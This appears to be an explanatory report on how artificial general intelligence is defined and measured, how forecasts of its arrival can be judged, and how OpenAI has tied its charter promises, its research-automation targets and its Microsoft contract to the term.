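# Artificial General Intelligence as a Planning Goal: How It Is Defined, and Whether Forecasts of It Repeat Earlier Over-optimism

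## What AGI means and what a forecast of it claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that performs at or above human level on "the vast majority" of cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that people do by thinking rather than by moving things. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives this as the common usage. The definition does not specify which people set the human level, which tasks count or how reliably the system must do them. Researchers also do not agree on a test for whether a system qualifies, according to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an explainer from the engineers' professional body.

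The vagueness has practical consequences because people now act on the idea. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, human-level AI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a target for the next ten years at many of the largest AI organisations over the past decade. Investors and governments make decisions that depend on whether and roughly when AGI arrives. But predictions of human-level machines are nearly as old as the field, and the early ones failed, including those of the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky.

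### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one task or a small set of related tasks. A translation program, a chess engine or a program that predicts protein shapes may do its job very well, but it cannot apply what it has learned to a different job. AGI would apply knowledge and skills from one kind of problem to another, and learn new skills as needed.

Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence differ in two ways, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) call performance and generality in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A system can have a lot of one and very little of the other. For example, the science journalist George Musser writes in *AI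 labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate but general.

Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as "Narrow Non-AI". Their examples of superhuman narrow AI are the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure better than the world's top scientists. They put the 2023 version of ChatGPT near the opposite corner. It could attempt a very wide range of tasks, but it did most of them about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.

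A system can gain depth without gaining breadth. A chess engine, for example, can get stronger every year and come no closer to drafting a letter. A general system can also be strong in some areas and weak in others. The same 2023 chatbots already wrote short essays and simple code about as well as a typical skilled adult, but were much worse at mathematics and at getting facts right. Genewein and colleagues expect this unevenness to last, so that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things. If they are right, the arrival date depends mostly on the tasks machines do worst, and a forecaster can learn little from a new record in a task where machines already lead.

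Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI, is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its exact definition also varies by author. Morris and colleagues require a system to outperform every human across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues require more. Their system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and perhaps do so in a tenth of the time. The experts can use only the technology of 2010. Without this kind of limit, they could build a superintelligence and have it do the work, so no machine could meet the definition.

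In everyday use, AGI and superintelligence often mean the same thing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University in the United States, describes "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence, or something else, such as machine consciousness. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, use AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median person. Forecast dates for such a system and for a superintelligence could be years apart, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge both forecasts.

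### Where the term came from

The aim of building general intelligence is much older than the term "AGI". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and his colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems "now reserved for humans". Dartmouth College, in *The Research Conference Where AI Began*, dates the birth of the field to the meeting that followed in 1956. The founders did not need a separate term for general intelligence because "artificial intelligence" covered it.

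Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 draft conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He feared that self-replicating machines, or factories that ran without people, would set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy to contain. By advanced AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. Morris and colleagues object that this definition relies on similarity to the brain, when a machine's capabilities should be enough. Gubrud partly addressed this point by adding that the systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, so long as they can replace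 human brains in the work.

Hardly anyone took up the phrase, and a second group came up with it independently a few years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

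The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that term, partly because it implied that everybody else's systems were weak, and partly because philosophers used it, following John Searle, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel also had reservations about "artificial general intelligence". He remarks that no real intelligence is totally general, and that nobody has a wholly clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

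In the book's definition, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, AGI means systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones their makers had not foreseen. Goertzel and Pennachin thus measured machines by how flexibly they learn, without comparing them to people, whereas Gubrud measured them by whether they could take over human work. The difference still matters because a system could plausibly satisfy one definition well before the other.

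For some years, only a small circle used the term. Goertzel told Musser that during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when funding and expectations were low, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* traces the term's popularity to computer scientists frustrated with the narrowness of their field. Companies later adopted it. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work". METR also lists xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build it. Anthropic's mission statement instead uses "transformative AI", a related term for AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

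### A goal, a forecast and a plan

"We are building AGI" states a goal, "AGI will arrive by 2030" is a forecast, and "We will do X before AGI arrives" is a plan. Speeches and strategy papers often combine the three in one paragraph, and sometimes in one sentence, but a person can hold any of them without the others.

Gubrud thought advanced AGI might arrive within the first few decades of the twenty-first century. He wanted governments to prepare for it, for instance with a global treaty against weapons in orbit, but he did not have the goal of building it. The Dartmouth group did have a goal, but its forecast was modest. It expected "a significant advance" on one or more of its problems from a summer's work, and its proposal gave no year for a machine equal to a person.

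Each statement would be mistaken under different conditions. The forecast is wrong if 2030 passes without a system that meets the definition. A company can miss that date by decades and still have been sincere about its goal. The plan is bad if X costs more than its expected benefit, whether or not AGI arrives by 2030. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if AGI came by 2030. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 5%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would think the forecast is probably wrong but still have reason to support the plan.

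The most common mistake is to treat a goal as a forecast. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, judges human-level capabilities across a broad spectrum likely if present trends continue, and he cites the declared goals of the leading AI companies in support. Those goals are some evidence, because they attract money and talented people, but they are weak evidence on their own, because researchers have had the same goal since 1955. The opposite mistake is to cite a forecast as proof of a goal. When METR documents that companies intend to build AGI, one of its references is a news report in which Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, predicts "full AGI by 2029".

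A complete forecast defines the event and gives a date, a probability, and any conditions. An example is "There is a 50% chance that by 2035 some system will do most cognitive tasks as well as the median person, provided that spending on computing keeps growing." "AGI by 2035" gives a date and names the event, but it doesn't define AGI or give a probability. Two people who give different years may agree entirely about what machines will be able to do, and differ only over what counts as AGI.

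### Four terms for judging forecasts

A forecaster's **median date** is the year by which she thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. If she gives a probability of 10% by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 75% by 2060, with the rest for later or never, her median date is 2035. She therefore sees an even chance that 2035 will end without AGI. For a group, the median date is the middle or combined answer. For example, three forecasters with medians of 2030, 2036 and 2080 have a middle answer of 2036.

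A median also doesn't show the spread around it. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth compounds, small uncertainties about its rate quickly become large ones about the outcome, so the median may be of little use for making decisions. For many precautions, the 10% chance by 2028 matters more than the 50% chance by 2035.

**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Under any one definition, AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on that event alone. The best available substitute is her record on many smaller questions that have already been resolved, but her accuracy on those may not carry over to AGI.

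Taking the **outside view** means forecasting a case from how similar cases turned out. For example, a builder studies the drawings for a new kitchen and promises it in six weeks, but his last twenty kitchens took ten weeks on average. A customer taking the outside view expects ten weeks, whatever the drawings look like. The forecast depends on which similar cases are chosen. For AGI, they might be earlier predictions of AGI or forecasts of other technologies, and the two could give different answers.

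**Over-optimism** in forecasting is a systematic tendency to predict arrival too early. A student who misses nine of the ten essay deadlines she sets herself is over-optimistic, but missing one in ten wouldn't show that. A single missed date for AGI is likewise weak evidence of over-optimism, especially if the forecaster gave AGI only even odds of arriving by then. The term doesn't imply that arrival would be welcome. Gubrud dreaded what he foresaw, but if he predicted it too early, he still erred in the optimistic direction.

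### The views in dispute

There are four competing views on how to treat AGI as a planning goal. The first is that AGI has already arrived, because existing systems are general enough to meet a reasonable definition. The second is that present forecasts repeat an old error, and that their predicted dates will pass without AGI, as earlier ones did. The third is that present forecasts rest on better evidence than earlier ones, particularly measured trends in computing and in what AI systems can do. The fourth is that AGI is the wrong thing to plan around, regardless of when it arrives, and that plans should be tied to something more specific.

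## The main definitions of AGI and what each would count as success

Deciding between these views requires a test of whether a system is AGI, which an operational definition includes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) groups the leading definitions by what each treats as the achievement, such as paid work, performance on tasks, a psychological profile or efficient learning. These are different quantities, so a system can be close to meeting one definition and far from meeting another.

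### Economic work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues see strengths in the definition's focus on what a system can do, regardless of how, and in its use of economic value, which people already measure. But anyone applying it would first have to decide what almost every word means.

The word "most" is ambiguous because valuable work can be measured in different ways. For example, an economy might have 100 workers, of whom 45 do desk work and earn 65% of all wages, while 55 do physical work and earn 35%. A system that outperforms every desk worker but no physical worker would cover most of the valuable work measured by wages, but less than half measured by number of workers. Measuring by hours or occupations could give other answers.

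The work that counts as "economically valuable" changes as machines improve. When a machine does a task cheaply, the price of the task usually falls, and the task makes up a smaller part of the economy. More of the remaining valuable work is then work machines can't do, so a system could improve for years without getting much closer to doing "most" of it. An evaluator could prevent this by using the jobs and wages of a fixed year, but the charter doesn't name one. Morris and colleagues add that some activities that take intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. Raising one's own children also takes intelligence, but it is unpaid.

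"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how long a system must work without human help. One system might work alone for a month, while another might need a person's approval every hour. "Outperform" could mean better, faster or cheaper. High-level machine intelligence, the target in many expert surveys, is stricter on this point because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

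It is also unclear whether a system must be doing the work to count as AGI, or only be able to do it. Morris and colleagues would count a system that is capable of a job, even though it may not do that job for legal, ethical or social reasons. Someone who looked for AGI in employment statistics would therefore date its arrival later than someone who tested systems in a laboratory, perhaps by many years.

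OpenAI's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. Other economic definitions use the results of work instead of the work itself. METR lists two: $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. Profit is a flawed measure because a narrow product can earn it too. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which generates billions without being generally intelligent.

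### Breadth and skill

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew up six principles for a better one. The definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both generality and performance. It should leave out physical tasks and count capabilities even if the system hasn't been deployed. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are harder to score automatically. The definition should also mark stages of progress, as engineers do for self-driving cars, because a single threshold gives no information until a system reaches it.

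They then proposed five levels of performance above "No AI". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a later paper on AI agents, summarises the thresholds:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile
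- Superhuman: better than every human

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, is a narrow system at the 99th-percentile level. A general system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and asking a person for help when needed. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" and found no public system that had reached "Competent AGI", the level they think best matches most older definitions. They place OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional AGI". If they are right, a forecast of Competent AGI could come true long before a forecast of AGI as the charter defines it.

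Morris and colleagues' scheme has only two grades of breadth, "a clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and "a wide range". It has no intermediate grade to separate a system that handles all office work from one that handles only writing, coding and arithmetic, though the two differ a great deal. It also lacks an agreed test. They call their placements of systems approximate and say that unambiguous ones would need a standard set of benchmark tasks.

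Autonomy has a separate scale, which *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. It makes sense to separate autonomy from capability because people choose how much freedom to give a system. A law firm might have a program that could run a whole case but use it only to check citations, making it a highly capable system in the role of a tool. Under the charter's wording, by contrast, a system must be highly autonomous to count as AGI.

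In a later Google DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues specify what "a wide range" should include by dividing cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give a system private tasks for each faculty, so that it could not have seen the answers in training, and an independent party would check the results. A large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to an American high-school diploma), would do the same tasks under the same conditions.

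The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in much of it. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. So far this is a plan for measurement, and the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems. They also find large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

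### Human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult both in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence. Psychologists built the model from more than a century of test results, using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some extent.

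The framework has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
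| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in long-term memory storage. The storage tests involve tasks that are easy for people, such as recalling the name of somebody met yesterday or a grocery list from an earlier conversation. In August 2026, the framework's website still showed scores for only these two models. The 57% therefore describes a 2025 model and should not be taken as the score of today's strongest systems.

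The scores also involve judgment. The framework is a list of tasks that anyone can use to grade a system by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. The illustrative questions are in English and assume a particular culture. The framework gives speed on simple tasks the same weight as reasoning, though Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

A harder question is whether to test the model alone or the whole system built around it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers use a model's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. A model that cannot store memories can reread a very long text in each conversation, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the internet. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including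 its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They concede that a model would then seem more intelligent in a better harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. For example, an assistant that saves notes to a file and reads them the next morning could pass the grocery-list test as a whole system, even though the model inside it would fail.

### Adding up the scores

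Suppose a system gets full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth, long-term memory storage. If progress towards AGI is measured by the arithmetic mean, the system scores (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90%. If it is measured by the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, the system scores 0% because one of the scores is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic method, but they discuss this very case. They say that a system with a 90% score and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong summary, because it lets excellence in one domain make up for complete failure in another. He replaces it with a family of means. For scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p,

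M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores harder still. As p falls without limit, only the lowest score matters. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On his measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

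The geometric mean is closer to the ordinary meaning of "general", since a general system should have no major gaps in its abilities. But it overcorrects by giving zero both to the nearly complete system in the example and to a system that can do nothing. It would also give zero to people who can't form new lasting memories because of a brain injury but still reason and converse well.

Fourati treats a score of zero as one millionth of full marks so that the geometric mean is not exactly zero. The system in the example would get a geometric mean of about 25% with this floor, but about 63% with a floor of one hundredth. Fourati also simulates a model that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage. On the current scores, that change adds three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean, with his floor, from about 15% to 54%. The same modest improvement would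 therefore look like slow progress to a forecaster who extrapolated from the arithmetic mean and a sudden leap to one who used the geometric mean.

In support of his measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which its strongest version scored about 18%. This is weak evidence, because the puzzles mainly test reasoning, and there is no reason why the percentage on one reasoning test should equal a score for ten domains. Requiring a minimum score in every domain would capture generality more directly than either kind of mean. Strength in mathematics could not make up for missing memory, and the result would not depend on an arbitrary floor.

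### Learning

The definitions so far mostly measure what a system can already do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill on tasks that are new to it, as Aguilera Briones summarises his view. Skill alone can be a misleading measure of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough practice data or built-in rules. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge, and one learns to play a new card game well after ten rounds while the other needs ten million to reach the same standard. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

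Chollet's test is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people find easy and that each follow an unfamiliar rule. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set. Scores have risen steeply since then, and those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are part of the current dispute over whether AGI has arrived. But Chollet's definition gives no pass mark for AGI, and the puzzles are a small sample of what a person might have to learn. A high score shows efficient learning on these puzzles, but it is less clear what it shows about learning to manage a building site or comfort a patient.

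Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a more abstract measure in 2007, which they called universal intelligence. In words, it is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. An environment μ is anything, such as a game or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.

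K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one billionth. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum (Σ) of the weighted rewards. Universal intelligence is a measure of learning because the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it can score well only by working out the rules as it goes.

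The formula is precise and doesn't refer to people, but it can't be used directly as a test. No program can compute K for every environment, so researchers can only approximate Υ. The weights also favour very simple worlds, so running a hospital, which would take a very long program to simulate, would count for almost nothing. The formula puts no limit on the computing power an agent may use, whereas Chollet cares about efficiency. Since Υ is a continuous scale, someone would still have to decide which value counts as AGI.

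### Which human sets the level

All of the definitions except Legg and Hutter's compare AI with people, but they differ in which people they use. Genewein and colleagues use roughly the median person. Burnell and colleagues use a sample of adults who finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues compare a system on each task with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing only against that of people fluent in English. METR's working definition requires expert-level performance, including on complex projects that last for months. The charter refers only to "humans".

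Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which people it is compared with. Most people don't speak Hungarian, so even a poor translation program translates it better than the average person, though it may still be much worse than the median translator and worse still than the best one. The gap between average and skilled people is smaller for everyday abilities, because nearly everyone has them. A standard based on the average person is therefore very easy to meet in specialised work but fairly demanding for tasks such as remembering yesterday's conversation, which GPT-5 could not do.

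Several of these standards are also higher than they look, because no single person meets them. A typical adult has the skills for a few occupations, but a Competent AGI must match the median practitioner at most cognitive tasks. Most people would also fall short of Burnell and colleagues' middle profile. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is higher, but still well below half. Hendrycks and colleagues say that scoring 100% on their test takes mastery of every area it covers, which is more than a college degree requires.

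Aguilera Briones shows how much the choice of definition matters by testing a single claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance could support the claim. Definitions based on levels, psychological profiles and learning did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The test used evidence from 2024 and 2025, and one person chose and scored the definitions, so it shows that the verdict can depend on the definition but does not establish whether the systems of 2026 are AGI.

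### Physical work, cost and reliability

Cooking, nursing and plumbing are economically valuable, so a literal reading of OpenAI's charter includes them. Morris and colleagues doubt that the company meant this, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. They exclude physical tasks from their own definition, arguing that machines lag there and that a system can be general without a body. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude motor skills, because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. Burnell and colleagues, however, include control of a body or robot arm among the abilities in their "generation" faculty. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed five tests for AGI, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a system could fail it even if it could do every office job.

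None of the four main approaches sets a limit on cost. A system that matched a lawyer's work but cost a thousand times as much could be a Competent AGI and score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but hardly anyone would use it. Burnell and colleagues treat speed as separate from the ten faculties but want evaluators to report it, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. For anyone planning for jobs or prices, when such a system becomes affordable may matter more than when it first passes a test.

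Reliability receives more attention, though rarely enough. Morris and colleagues reject the argument that language models are already AGI, partly because a system that can do mathematics doesn't perform well enough if it isn't reliably correct. In the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, avoiding made-up facts is worth 4% of the total, so a system that constantly makes up facts could still score 96%. Small error rates also add up over long jobs, which a test of short questions would not reveal. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step job only about 36% of the time.

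### Whether "human-level" has a fixed meaning

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that choosing a comparison group is not enough to define "human-level". People differ in upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed standard for which tasks to compare them on, how to combine their abilities, or how much time and equipment to allow. Even with a standard human, he argues, "human-level" would not mean "general", because people are good at the tasks their surroundings prepared them for and fail at others, such as large-scale arithmetic, that are trivial for machines. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't be the basis of a theory.

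He would therefore ask anyone who claims that a system is AGI to specify a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Without these, he says, the claim is undefined rather than false. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on written tasks and 0.2 on video tasks, and the pass mark is 0.7. If nine tasks in ten are written, it passes with an average of 0.83, but the same system fails with an average of 0.55 if only half are written.

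Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. Replacing 1% of the tasks can change an average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.01, so a system well above the pass mark would keep its status. But if slight changes in wording can make a system fail, then a small change to every task could lower the average a lot.

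One can reply that a vague term can still have clear cases. No exact height makes someone tall, but a man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half is not. Likewise, a pocket calculator is not AGI, while a machine that could learn and do every human job as well as the best people in it, reliably and at a lower cost, would be AGI under every definition that compares machines with people. These classifications hold for any reasonable choice of tasks, so Majumdar's argument does not undermine them.

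The reply is sound, but it helps less with dates, because forecasts are mostly about the years in which systems move from one clear case towards the other. In those years, the answer can depend on which tasks and people are chosen. Vagueness is also not the only source of disagreement. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, terms such as "art" or "democracy" whose users disagree about what deserves the name. Two people may know everything about a system's abilities and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one values learning and the other values useful work.

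| Definition | Comparison group | Tasks | Test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter | "Humans", not specified | Most economically valuable work | None given | No unit for "most", and no limit on cost |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Median adult with the relevant skill | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new ones | A standard benchmark that does not yet exist | Only two grades of breadth |
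| Burnell and colleagues, cognitive framework | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties | Percentile in each faculty on private tasks | Missing tests, and no published profile of a real system |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten domains from human psychology | Hand-graded tasks, with 100% as AGI | The total can hide a missing ability |
| Chollet | People who find the puzzles easy | Tasks new to the system | ARC-AGI puzzles | One type of puzzle, and no pass mark for AGI |
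| Legg and Hutter | None | Every environment a computer could simulate | Weighted sum of rewards | Impossible to compute exactly, and no pass mark |

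## How AI companies and governments build AGI into their plans

Some organisations have attached promises, money or legal duties to AGI even though it is loosely defined. Someone then has to decide whether AGI has arrived or is close. Since 2025, several organisations have moved towards tying their plans to something easier to observe instead.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI said it would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition.

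This condition is a forecast. It is met once the rival is judged more likely than not to succeed within two years, so OpenAI would have to act before anyone had built AGI. A promise meant to prevent a race has to work this way, because it would come too late if it took effect only once AGI existed. But the charter doesn't specify whose forecast counts. If the rival put its chance at 60% and OpenAI put it at 30%, the two companies would have no agreed way to settle the disagreement, and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to prefer its own estimate.

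The condition in OpenAI's charter came close to being met in March 2025, when Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused developer, told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", its preferred term, in late 2026 or early 2027. Taken at face value, that forecast put a rival's success within about two years. OpenAI kept competing. It could have rejected the forecast, denied that powerful AI was the same as AGI, or disputed that Anthropic was the right kind of project, but the charter did not require it to give a reason.

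OpenAI cited this promise in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of three features of its structure that favoured a good outcome. The others were a cap on shareholders' returns, meant to weaken the incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit, and control by a nonprofit that could override the for-profit business's interests. The essay gave no date for AGI. OpenAI treated both early and late arrival as possible, and argued that the safest combination was an early start followed by slow progress. Much of the essay's advice, such as releasing systems gradually so that people can adapt, would make sense whether AGI arrives early or late.

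OpenAI has since given up the promise and the cap. It dropped the cap when it restructured its for-profit arm in October 2025, and Euronews (2026) reported the following April that it would no longer step aside for a safer rival. Euronews linked the change to a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. The charter's promise would have addressed the danger of a race differently, by concentrating effort in a single leading project. OpenAI still uses the term AGI, and its *Built for broad benefit* gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

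### A research target that outsiders could check

OpenAI's most specific targets are now for automating its own research. In October 2025 it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced, in a statement called "Research acceleration", that by its own measurements it had an automated research intern, meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would each take a skilled researcher a few days.

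This is much easier to check than "AGI" because the definition specifies one kind of work, a rough task length and human direction. An evaluator could give the system 200 tasks that each took OpenAI's researchers two to five days. If reviewers who don't know who did the work accept 150 of the results, the system has succeeded on 75% of that sample. To test for AGI in the same way, an evaluator would first have to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with and the pass mark.

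The target still leaves room for judgment. OpenAI chose and graded the tasks, and a company can raise its success rate by counting only the tasks it has described most carefully. According to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026), people also had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Whether those tasks count as successes depends on how much direction an intern may receive.

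The 2028 target is harder to assess. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described the automated researcher as a system that can carry out larger research projects on its own. Part of a researcher's job is choosing which questions are worth a year's work, and reviewers may need years to tell whether a choice was good. An automated researcher would also not necessarily be AGI, because it could design excellent experiments on language models but be unable to teach a class of ten-year-olds. OpenAI could therefore meet its target in March 2028 without settling the dispute about AGI.

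### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which first invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, depended on the definition of AGI. Under the original terms, Microsoft had rights only to technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in OpenAI's charter. The board could therefore end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best technology by applying a definition that has no agreed test.

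In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial test to their agreement, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. METR takes its $100 billion definition of AGI from a December 2024 TechCrunch article about this agreement. The test protected Microsoft because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and looked many years away from meeting it, however capable its models became. Profits are also easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", though the companies might still have disagreed about whether a system that had not yet generated the profits could do so.

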